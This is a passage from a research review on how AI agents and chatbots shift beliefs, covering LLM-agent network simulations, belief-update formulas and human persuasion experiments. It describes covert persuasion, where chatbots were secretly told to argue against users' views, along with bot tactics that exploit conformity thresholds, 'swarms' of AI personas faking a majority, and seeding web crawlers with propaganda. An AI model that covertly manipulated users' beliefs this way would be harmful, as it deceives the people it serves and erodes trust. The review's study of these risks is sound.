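The visibility experiment is consistent with this. It had one AI agent and 50 human-like agents, and the researchers varied how many of the 50 could see the AI's posts. The share of the population that ended against was 10.4% when nobody could see them, 23.4% when half could, and 42.9% when everyone could. Making one agent visible to all 50 raised that share by more than 30 percentage points, while 20 agents among 200 had no detectable effect, even though they made up a larger proportion of the population.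 Exposure seems to matter more than the number of agents, as it does in the averaging models.

If each agent reads five posts per round, a fully visible AI would always supply one of them, or 20%, while 20 AIs among 200 people would write only about 9% of the posts. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because 80 AIs would write about 29% of the posts, yet they gained only 12.5 points on abortion. The two experiments also differ in population size, which may matter too. Putting one fully visible AI among 200 people would be a fairer comparison.

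Tone also mattered. Compassionate arguments changed the views of more agents overall than moral condemnation did, but condemnation had a disproportionate effect on agents with strong prior commitments.

### After the agents leave

He and colleagues removed the 80 AI agents partway through to see whether the changes would last. When the agents left at round 10, the share against ended only about 1 point above the baseline. When they left at round 20, part of the shift remained. When they left at round 30, beliefs followed a course that the researchers describe as statistically equivalent to the one when the agents stayed. They conclude that beliefs become self-sustaining once a campaign has lasted long enough.

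However, only 5.5 points remained in that last case, compared with 12.5 in the main experiment, where the AIs stayed to the end. If both figures are right, more than half of the effect disappeared within 20 rounds, and "equivalent" may mean only that the runs varied too much for the test to detect the difference.

The late departure also gave beliefs less time to drift back, 20 rounds instead of 40. Suppose the effect was 12.5 points at round 30 and shrank by the same percentage each round, to 5.5 by round 50. At that rate, an effect of 5 points at round 10 would have shrunk to 1 by the end, about what the researchers found. Steady fading can explain this pattern without a threshold. Runs of 100 rounds would show whether the remaining 5.5 points were stable or still fading. Anchored people in the equations drift back in the same way, and a profile that stays in an agent's prompt might act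 as an anchor.

### One persuader or two

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) covers many more conditions. It combines four models, five networks and 55 policy statements, with either one persuader or two opposing ones, and runs each combination twice, for a total of 4,400 runs. The networks have 18 to 42 agents and copy the structure of real Twitter networks. The first persuader occupies the most-followed position, and the program fixes its belief at 1. If there is a second persuader, the program fixes its belief at 0.

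After each of ten rounds, the researchers asked all the other agents a question with seven possible answers and averaged the answers, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. They had already asked each model the same question without any profile or posts, to learn which way it leaned by itself.

With one persuader, beliefs generally moved away from the language model's leaning and towards the persuader. With two, they ended much closer to the leaning. Under averaging, two stubborn agents would draw people to a point that depends only on how much weight each one has, regardless of subject. But with all four language models, agents ended higher on climate and economic policy than on cultural questions. The model's leaning works somewhat like an anchor, except that no researcher set it and every agent in the population shares it.

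Each message that an agent saw directly from one of two rival persuaders was associated with a small move towards that persuader. Over ten rounds, these moves added up to roughly 0.16 to 0.26 of the scale for the first persuader and 0.22 to 0.32 for the second. Messages that ordinary agents passed on were associated with smaller total moves. With a single persuader, agents who saw more of its messages did not consistently move further, even though the population moved towards it. Perhaps the first few messages accounted for most of the movement. The researchers did not assign exposure at random, so they treat these figures as associations.

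With one persuader, 22–52% of agents in the densest network moved noticeably towards the persuader, depending on the model, compared with 69–83% in the sparser networks. With two persuaders, more agents moved towards the first one in the dense network than in the sparser ones. But only one of the five networks was dense, so some other feature of it may explain these differences. The researchers also gave agents closer to a persuader in the network a starting belief closer to the persuader's, which makes it hard to separate the effects of position and initial belief.

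The agents rarely said they had changed their minds. Only 0.18% of their messages expressed a reversal, and 12.4% a softening, although the probability measure showed many larger shifts. He et al. classified posts, so they may have missed shifts that the agents didn't express. But a shift in answer probabilities that never affects what an agent writes perhaps should not count as a change of belief.

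### Persuaders that give way

A language model instructed to argue for a position does not necessarily behave as a stubborn agent. In *To Manipulate or Not*, Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026) ran 480 debates of 20 rounds on whether human activity or natural processes are the main cause of climate change. They paired GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in every combination. One side, the "opponent", had instructions to argue for human causes, natural causes or a neutral view, and in half of the debates also to manipulate and persuade. The other side, the "discussant", had no assigned position. Both rated the issue repeatedly on a scale from 0 (natural causes) to 6 (human causes).

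Opponents told to argue for natural causes began with an average rating of 2.6, barely on their own side of the scale, and ended at 3.9, on the other side. Across all the debates, the opponents' ratings moved further than the discussants'. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) similarly reports that chatbots talking to people shifted toward the other side's views, while the people's own opinions barely moved.

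Whether the two sides came closer together depended on which models were talking:

| Discussant | Opponent | Average gap before | Average gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | 1.47 | 0.21 |
| Gemini | Gemini | 1.85 | 1.60 |
| Luna | Gemini | 2.20 | 3.03 |
| Gemini | Luna | 1.63 | 2.33 |

The small change between two Gemini models could be chance, but the other three are too large for that.

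Siahkamari and colleagues conclude that the instruction to manipulate had no reliable effect, but one of their tests was unlikely to detect an effect. They averaged the discussants' movement towards human causes over all the debates. A successful manipulator would increase that movement when arguing for human causes and reduce it when arguing for natural ones, so the two effects would largely cancel. The change in the gap is a better measure, although it does not show which side moved. On average, the gap narrowed by 0.21 with the instruction and widened by 0.23 without it, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

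The opponent's assigned position made little difference. Over twenty rounds, discussants moved 0.52 points towards natural causes when the opponent argued for natural causes, and 0.26 points in the same direction when it argued for human causes, a difference of about a quarter of a point.

### What the hidden rule looks like

The simplest way to study an agent's rule is to show it the same situation many times. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) gave a model a yes-or-no question, its supposed earlier answer, and the percentage of its ten peers who had answered the opposite. They asked for a final answer and repeated each situation 30 times.

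The models' responses to disagreement followed an S-shaped curve, whereas under averaging, twice as much disagreement has twice the effect. The models almost never switched under weak pressure, switched much more often around a threshold, and almost always switched beyond it. Gemini 1.5 Flash generally switched only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini switched when only a minority did.

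The direction of the change also mattered. On questions about attitudes, Gemini had a 50% chance of switching from yes to no when 63% of its peers disagreed, but 93% had to disagree for it to have the same chance of switching from no to yes. With ten peers, a manipulator would need seven bots to promote "no" and all ten to promote "yes". On questions about values and opinions, Gemini switched more easily from no to yes.

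A threshold of this kind could explain why 20 AI agents had no visible effect on the population in He and colleagues' study, but so could a smooth rule, if the effect was too small to stand out from ordinary variation. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert used prompts that contain no arguments, so they measured conformity to a number.

The rule is not always a simple threshold. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked Mistral 7B, a small model, whether it would share a political post, given how many of the accounts it followed had already shared it. When 2 out of 10 had shared the post, the model shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 out of 100 had, the model shared it 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. The proportion is the same in both cases, so a rule based only on proportions cannot describe this behaviour.

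Baumann and Starnini measured these probabilities for a wide range of cases and put them into equations. The equations predicted how far posts spread through networks of 1,000 such agents, including how many initial sharers were needed to set off a large cascade. The predictions failed when they used a rule based only on proportions.

This is the best evidence that researchers can recover a hidden rule, but the task was unusually easy because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers. An agent with a profile, a history and a feed full of arguments could respond to far more than anyone could test one case at a time. The agents were also deciding whether to share a post, which doesn't require believing it.

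Researchers usually model richer conversations by fitting a known equation to the agents' opinions. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* reports that the Friedkin-Johnsen rule closely describes how language-model agents' opinions change from one round to the next. The rule predicts later rounds less accurately because errors accumulate.

In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, every new belief is an average of existing and initial beliefs, so nobody can move outside the group's initial range. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) finds that agents from some language-model families do leave that range. Their anchor seems to differ from their initial opinion. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) adds a separate bias term for the same reason. These findings are consistent with the study with two persuaders, where agents were pulled towards the model's own leaning.

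### Taking the belief out of the model

Researchers can also avoid the hidden rule by storing the belief outside the language model, as ScioMind does with its movable anchor. The language model still reads and writes the messages, while a formula updates the belief.

Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, base their formula on the way Bayesian reasoning adds up evidence. A language model picks out the arguments in each message, and the program gives each one a strength $s_i$ between 0 and 1 and a sign $p_i$, which is +1 for arguments in favour and −1 for arguments against. The agent's stance *S*, from −1 to 1, is then

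$$S = \frac{2}{1+e^{-L}} - 1, \qquad L = \sum_i p_i \ln(1 + s_i\gamma_i)$$

For the arguments an agent starts with, $\gamma_i$ is the anchoring setting *a*. For later arguments it is the uptake setting *u*, which controls how open the agent is to new evidence.

Suppose *a* is 0.7 and an agent starts with three arguments in favour, each with a strength of 0.8, which give it a stance of 0.58. It then reads five equally strong arguments against. Its stance falls to 0.29 if *u* is 0.2, and to about −0.03, just past neutral, if *u* is 0.4. More arguments against would lower its stance further, so anchoring in this formula only delays a persistent manipulator.

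However, when two arguments on the same side are very similar, the program counts only the stronger one. A bot that repeats one argument a thousand times therefore gains almost nothing after the first time, whereas under averaging it would eventually win everyone over. A language model could get around this by finding new arguments. The formula also has no separate belief weight for each source, so an argument counts the same whether it comes from a friend or a stranger.

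The result can depend on whether the agents revise their own stances or a formula does it for them. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues had pairs of agents start 1.5 points apart and debate for 15 rounds. The pairs ended 1.12 points apart on average when the agents were prompted to revise their own stances, and 0.53 points apart when the formula updated them. This comparison does not show which result is closer to human behaviour. When the researchers applied the formula to the discussions of 2,495 real people, its typical error in predicting their final stances was 0.466, compared with 0.489 when they assumed that nobody changed their mind.

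*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* measures how much language distorts a belief by comparing the speaker's stored belief with the one that reaches listeners. One model turns the speaker's belief, stored as a number, into a comment, and a second reading turns the comment back into a number for the listeners. Llama-4-Scout's slant against the rail project was one kind of distortion, and each of the other models had its own. The two GPT models made moderate views sound more extreme on both sides. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mainly exaggerated opposition, so a belief of 0.35 reached listeners as 0.24.

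These distortions look minor in a single message. The number listeners received correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 with the speaker's belief. But when agents had almost no anchor, one-sided errors built up, as in the Llama population that drifted from 0.50 to 0.01. The Claude population ended at 0.15. The GPT-5.4 population stayed at 0.50, and the population using the smaller GPT model reached 0.44, because these models' exaggerations on the two sides largely cancelled out.

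Suppose every message arrives 0.02 lower than the speaker intended. If people fully adopt the average of what they hear, their shared belief drops by 0.02 per round, from 0.5 to 0 in 25 rounds. If they instead give half the weight to a fixed anchor of 0.5, it levels off at 0.48.

A one-sided distortion thus acts like an unintended extra bot. An ordinary language-model simulation stores no beliefs to compare with the messages, so researchers might mistake the distortion's effect for a finding about society. If the effects of the distortion and the bots simply add up, subtracting the results of a run without bots would remove the distortion. But if agents respond along an S-shaped curve, the distortion may bring them close to the threshold, making the bots appear more powerful than they are.

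An external formula makes the cause of a change easier to find, but it also determines some results in advance. The Bayesian belief layer cannot produce a tipping point, whatever the language model writes, because its update rule doesn't allow one. To learn whether a small group of bots can suddenly tip a population, a researcher would have to find the answer in evidence about people and then build it into the formula.

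### Models responding to prompts

All of these simulations may show how models respond to prompts rather than how people respond to arguments. The debates about climate change give some support to this objection. Under the same instructions, two Luna models converged while a Luna and a Gemini model moved apart, and people cannot resemble both pairs. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert state that they make no claims about how humans act.

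Direct comparisons support the objection. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses online discussions in which the person who started the thread confirmed whether a reply had changed their view. Models and people agreed on the strongest signs of a persuasive reply, but the models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. The models were also harder to persuade when they judged a discussion as an observer than when they played the person in it. He and colleagues' comparison of compassionate and condemning messages depends on this kind of sensitivity, so its results may not hold for people.

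The models may also be too easily influenced. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) created a language-model "twin" for each participant in a large set of four-person discussions. The spread of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 on average among the real participants and by 0.34 among twins based on Llama-3.1-8B. The twins moved towards their partners' views more strongly than people did, so a simulation built from such agents could overstate a persistent bot's effect on real people.

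Researchers can correct some of this with human data. When Chuang and colleagues trained the same model on some of the human discussions and tested it on groups it had not seen, the fall in spread was 0.06, much closer to the human figure. Training also made the twins respond to their partners more as people do. The twins still made larger errors when they continued from their own earlier messages than from what people had written. This is a concern for simulations of manipulation, which may run for 50 rounds instead of three.

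In the thesis *Influencing Belief in LLM-Based Agent Networks*, Burmester (2026) used human data to determine how agents update their beliefs. A separate program, trained on 46,846 threads from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, scores how persuasive each message is and sets how far the reader's stance moves. In simulations with this program, bots that imitated scientific authority moved agents furthest and fastest, while emotional bots did worse than the control conditions. Burmester could do only a few runs, so the ranking is uncertain. People who post on ChangeMyView have also asked others to challenge their views, unlike most people who encounter propaganda.

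Defenders of language-model simulations can also point to their success in predicting experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes research in which GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments had a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.94 with the measured average effects. This is good evidence that a model can predict which messages will work better than others, but weaker evidence about long campaigns. The Bayesian belief layer shows how a population can drift from an even split to near-unanimity when each message, taken alone, is almost as accurate.

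The objection does not apply when the population consists of language models. Baumann and Starnini point out that AI agents already post on social media and interact with one another there. Researchers can study those agents directly by running simulations with the same model and prompts.

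## Do real people revise their beliefs as the models assume?

People revise their beliefs only partly as the models assume. In laboratory games, many people roughly average their neighbours' opinions. A single conversation with an AI can shift someone's views by ten points or more on a 100-point scale, but most of that shift fades within months. An AI that argues covertly during everyday use seems to persuade far less.

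### Averaging or working out the evidence

People who average take opinions at face value. The main alternative is Bayesian learning, in which people work out what evidence lies behind each opinion and avoid counting the same evidence twice. If Ben and Cal oppose the tram line only because of something Ann told them, someone who averages still counts three separate objections, while a Bayesian who knows the history counts them as one.

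*Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2020) compared the two rules in experiments with 665 villagers in India and 350 university students in Mexico City. Each participant joined a network of seven people and received a private clue about which of two answers was correct. Everyone made a guess, saw their neighbours' guesses, and guessed again over several rounds. Because participants saw guesses and not degrees of belief, averaging here means following the majority.

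The two rules differ most clearly in what the researchers call a clan, a group whose members each have more links inside the group than outside it. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal see one another's guesses, and each also sees the guesses of one outsider. If all three friends start with a wrong guess and follow the majority, they stay wrong forever, because one outsider can never outvote two friends. A Bayesian may realise that the friends' repeated guesses contain no new evidence, and switch.

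| Behaviour that points to averaging | Indian villagers | Mexican students |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a clan's wrong answer when a Bayesian would switch | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| Not copying a neighbour who sees everything they see and more | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| Reacting to neighbours after learning which answer most clues favoured | 94.5% | 60.0% |
| Reacting to someone who has nothing new to tell them | 93.1% | 61.4% |

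Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimate that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian, and that the rest averaged. The standard errors are 13 and 18 percentage points, so if the two groups had the same share of Bayesians, a gap of 40 points would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The table shows a clearer difference in how the two groups behaved.

Other experiments have also given mixed results. Chandrasekhar and colleagues describe one with three-person networks, in which people behaved like Bayesians, and another with four-person networks, in which they counted the same information twice. A field experiment by Mobius, Phan and Szeidl compared averaging with a rule under which people pass on where their information came from. *Communication Learning in Social Networks* (2012) describes its evidence as generally favouring the Bayesian approach. Keeping track of sources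 would help against bots, because a bot's claim would count once even if five friends repeated it.

The villagers' behaviour supports averaging only in a crude form, which greatly changes how much influence a bot can have. Suppose the outsider in the clan example is a bot, and Ann, Ben and Cal each give it a third of the weight. If they averaged degrees of belief, the bot would close 99% of the gap between their beliefs and its own in 12 rounds, but if they follow the majority, it never changes any of their guesses. The theorem that a lone bot eventually converts everyone assumes that people respond to small differences in one another's beliefs, which they may be unable to do if they see only votes or purchases.

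These experiments also leave out trust. Participants were anonymous and had no reason to think anyone was trying to mislead them, so the results cannot show how people would revise the weight they give to a manipulator.

### How far one contact moves people

Research on persuasion by AI measures something closer to a belief weight. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. Four leading models moved people by 9 to 12 points compared with a control group, while a 200-word message without a conversation moved them by about 7.

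Effects on support for election candidates seem to be smaller. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, with more than 2,000 participants in the American one. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, report that about six minutes with an AI that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of a typical political advertisement. A model that gives a source one fixed weight would not account for this difference between subjects.

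It would also miss the effect of how much the source says. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in experiments with 6,923 people. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters. It wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect on opinions better than the number of accurate claims did.

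The same experiments are evidence against a strict form of bounded confidence. Among people who initially opposed the AI's position, 48% supported it after the conversation. Some of them may have opposed it only slightly, but a model in which people ignore everyone they disagree with would still not predict this shift. However, the researchers paid participants, which made them less likely to avoid an unwelcome source. Bounded confidence may describe which sources people choose better than it describes how they react once they are listening.

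Digico assumes that people cannot tell human videos from AI ones. Whether they can may matter less for persuasion than it seems. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports that AI-written policy messages moved views by 9.74 points on average. Labelling the messages as AI-written instead of human-written changed this effect by about one point, which could be due to chance, even though nearly all participants believed the labels.

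### When people ignore a message or move away from it

Under averaging, everyone who gives a source any weight moves at least slightly towards it. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, found more varied reactions. Their 304 participants rated factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100, read a short AI answer about each, and rated them again. On average, ratings moved towards the AI's side by 15.4 points for factual claims and 10.9 for opinions. But ratings did not change in 22% of cases, and in 19% they moved away from the AI's position.

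Some of the movement in the wrong direction came from participants misreading which side the AI was on, which happened in about 10% of cases. When Wu and colleagues classified responses by the side participants thought the AI had taken, the share that moved away fell to 12%. Misreading is one of the kinds of noise that Steiglechner and colleagues distinguish, and it occurred here even with short, written answers.

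The style and content of the AI's answers also affected its influence. Ratings moved 10.6 points when the AI sounded hesitant, 13.2 when it sounded emphatic and 15.6 when its tone was neutral. Answers with more facts, statistics and citations moved people about 4 points further than those with fewer.

People with stronger initial beliefs moved less, partly because of the scale. Someone at 95 who reads an AI answer on their own side can move only five more points in that direction, so the smaller movement doesn't by itself show that strong believers give other sources less weight. They also switched sides less often, as averaging would predict even if everyone gave the AI the same weight. If the AI's position is 100 and its weight is 0.3, a person at 45 moves to 61.5 and changes sides, while a person at 5 moves further, to 33.5, but stays on the same side.

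### One voice or several

In plain averaging, the manipulators' influence depends on their total weight, while in other models it also depends on how many there are. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tested whether the number matters by having 94 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents in a group all took the same side, and the arguments were the same for every group size. Participants always knew they were talking to AIs, according to NUS Computing's *When AI Talks in Groups*.

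When the agents disagreed with participants, three agents moved opinions 0.51 points towards the agents' position on a six-point scale. With one agent, opinions moved 0.16 points away from it. Five agents did not move opinions significantly more than one did, although 20% of people in the five-agent group reported pressure to agree, compared with 12% and 3% in the other two groups. Song and colleagues suggest that some people resisted because five unanimous opponents felt like a threat to their freedom to decide.

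That explanation is plausible, but the study was too small to establish it. With about 31 people in each group, the difference between two groups would typically vary by about 0.2 points by chance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of five agents.

In *The More, the Stronger?* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025), participants who discussed two paintings did change their opinions significantly more after talking to five agents than after talking to one. Perhaps people mind being outnumbered less when the subject is a painting, or the different results are due to chance.

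Unanimity also seems to matter. In Lee's experiment with 127 people (*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, 2026), participants changed their opinions faster and became more confident when all the agents agreed, and changed their opinions more slowly when one agent dissented. This suggests that manipulators gain from appearing to be many, as in the model where bots make people fall silent, but that one visible opponent can reduce the gain.

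### How much of the change lasts

As anchoring predicts, most of the change fades after the persuader leaves. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a chat with GPT-4o remained after one month. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, about a third remained after more than a month. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people again after 5 to 10 months (median 10). The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

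These figures give a rough estimate of how large an anchor could be. If a round lasts one day and 40% of a shift remains after 30 days, people lose about 3% of the remaining shift per day. An anchor of 3% would be enough to cause this loss, but the true anchor could be smaller, because friends who never talked to the AI also pull a person back.

But a single constant anchor does not fit the later results. People persuaded by AI kept 14% of the change after ten months. If they had lost the same percentage every day, they would have kept about 82% after one month, or about 70% if the ten-month figure is at the bottom of its margin of error. The two studies used different AI models and issues, so the comparison is imprecise, but it suggests that much of a change fades quickly and a small part lasts. People may also differ, with some returning to their old view within weeks and others adopting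 the new one for good.

A bot with 1% of the weight moves a population from 0 to 0.24 if everyone has a 3% anchor. With an anchor of 0.65%, the value that would fit the ten-month figure, the same bot moves the population to 0.60. The same kind of evidence therefore supports very different predictions about manipulation, depending on when researchers ask their follow-up question.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

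Participants in most of these experiments had agreed to discuss a subject with a persuader. Nature Asia (2025) points out that people in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might not carry over to real political settings.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried to test persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 Americans use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some people's chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. These chatbots were told to raise the subject only when it fitted naturally into a conversation. Everyone else kept the normal version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic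 income at the end of the study.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in the share of people on the AI's side | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-percentage-point change could be due to chance, but the change on the full scale was just large enough to be statistically significant.

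Lack of exposure explains part of the difference. After five weeks, only a third of people with the covert version had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to the news digest and suggested financial topics on the home page, and the share rose to 60% by the end of the study. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations.

People who did receive a persuasive message moved by an estimated 0.09 points, about a fifth as far as people in the open conversation. Each covert message typically had 54 words in sentences about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But people who encountered the subject did so in three to five conversations on average, so over the eight weeks they read roughly as much about it as people in the open conversation did. The amount of text therefore doesn't explain the weaker effect. Velez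 and colleagues suggest that a brief mention persuades less than a sustained argument. The effect of early mentions may also have faded before the final survey.

Averaging models predict that the effects of repeated messages accumulate, but Velez and colleagues found no clear sign of this. Weekly surveys showed no steady growth in persuasion. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest openings, but they were no more persuaded.

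This is weaker evidence against averaging than it looks. If each conversation had the same effect, the overall result implies a gap of only about 0.03 standard deviations between the two groups, which the study could not reliably detect. The study rules out a large build-up over eight weeks, but a slow one could still become large over several years.

### Trust over weeks and months

The chatbot study also gives some evidence of how trust in a source changes. During the four weeks before the persuasion began, the average trust rating rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The gain was small, and the researchers had no comparison group that could show what caused it.

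At the end of the study, people who used the covert version trusted the chatbot about as much as the others did. But they were more likely to say that it felt biased and was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. In a model, they might eventually see fewer of its messages, even if they still gave each one the same weight. A researcher who recorded only a trust rating would miss this change.

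It is also unclear whether a trust rating measures belief weight. The covert messages moved people who had trusted the platform beforehand by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, but that difference could easily be due to chance. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* provides better evidence that suspicion reduces influence within a single conversation. In its experiment, ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased.

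None of this gives modellers a rule for updating the weight people give a source. For that, they would need to know how much trust a source loses when people catch it misleading them, how quickly it can regain that trust, and whether a long good record protects it. The eight-week chatbot study cannot provide this information, because most people in it never caught the chatbot in a lie.

### Real campaigns and AI swarms

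In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a human-operated influence campaign on Twitter, and exposure to it also appears to have been limited. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content. The research detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

If so, a user in that 1% saw about 230 times as much of the content as an average user outside it. This is closer to the example in which only one person in 100 listens to the bot, where closing half the gap would take about 19 years at one round per day. It is very different from a model in which everyone gives the bot 1% of their weight.

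Failing to detect an effect does not prove there was none. A shift of one percentage point, like the one in the chatbot study, would be hard to find outside an experiment. Schroeder and colleagues say the Russian campaign also aimed to spread uncertainty and distrust, which measures of opinion and turnout could miss.

They warn that AI could remove the limits of human-run campaigns. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that keep stable identities, coordinate towards a shared goal, adapt to people's responses and need little human supervision.

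Deepfakes and fabricated news outlets have already influenced election debates, and language models have changed people's deeply held beliefs in the laboratory. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers' web crawlers will collect them.

Schroeder and colleagues' larger claims are projections. One operator might run thousands of AI personas, test millions of message variants and make a fringe view look like the majority's. The personas might stay in a community for years and gradually change what its members consider normal. They say these harms depend on how platforms recommend content, what advertisers reward and how well moderators detect coordination. Some trends could also reduce the harm, they note, such as people relying more on verified news outlets.

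The experiments with groups of agents give some support to the idea that a false majority can pressure people, but the experiments were short, and the participants had to read what the agents wrote. The weak result for covert persuasion doesn't refute the warning, because a chatbot has to wait for its user to raise a suitable subject, whereas a swarm can start discussions itself and pose as many different people. The existing evidence doesn't show whether a swarm could hold enough people's attention for long enough.

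### Why matching one conversation is not enough

Modellers now have good estimates of how far one conversation or message moves people in an experiment, and reasonable estimates of how much of that change remains after a month. But models that use the same values for both can still make very different predictions.

Suppose a person at 50 talks to an AI whose position counts as 100, and moves to 63. The AI's weight in that conversation is 0.26. The table shows four possible rules for what happens if they have one such conversation every month. "Fading" means that 60% of the distance from the starting belief disappears between conversations.

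| Rule | After one chat | One month after a single chat | After 12 monthly chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant weight, no fading | 63 | 63 | 99 |
| Weight halves after each chat, no fading | 63 | 63 | 72 |
| Constant weight, fading | 63 | 55 | 68 |
| Weight halves after each chat, fading | 63 | 55 | 50 |

An experiment that measures only the immediate effect cannot distinguish between these rules. A follow-up after one month counts against the first two, since real people lose much of the change. The last two still predict the same results for anything that can be measured from a single conversation. They differ only in the weight update, but after a year one leaves the person clearly on the AI's side and the other leaves them where they started.

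To predict the effect on a population, we also need to know how much of a change in belief people pass on. The persuasion experiments don't show this, because they measured the views of people who talked to the AI but not those of their friends. If friends average degrees of belief, someone who has moved from 50 to 63 will slightly raise the belief of each one. But if they follow the majority, as most of the Indian villagers did, that person may have no effect on anyone.

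Starnini and colleagues report that large behavioural datasets have made opinion models easier to test, but that the data often give indirect or biased information about what people believe. Such data can also fit several explanations, as with the election swings that resembled a voter model with zealots. A convincing test would have to follow the same people long enough to record what they see, whom they trust and what they pass on, and then check the model's predictions against later changes that the modeller had not used to fit it.
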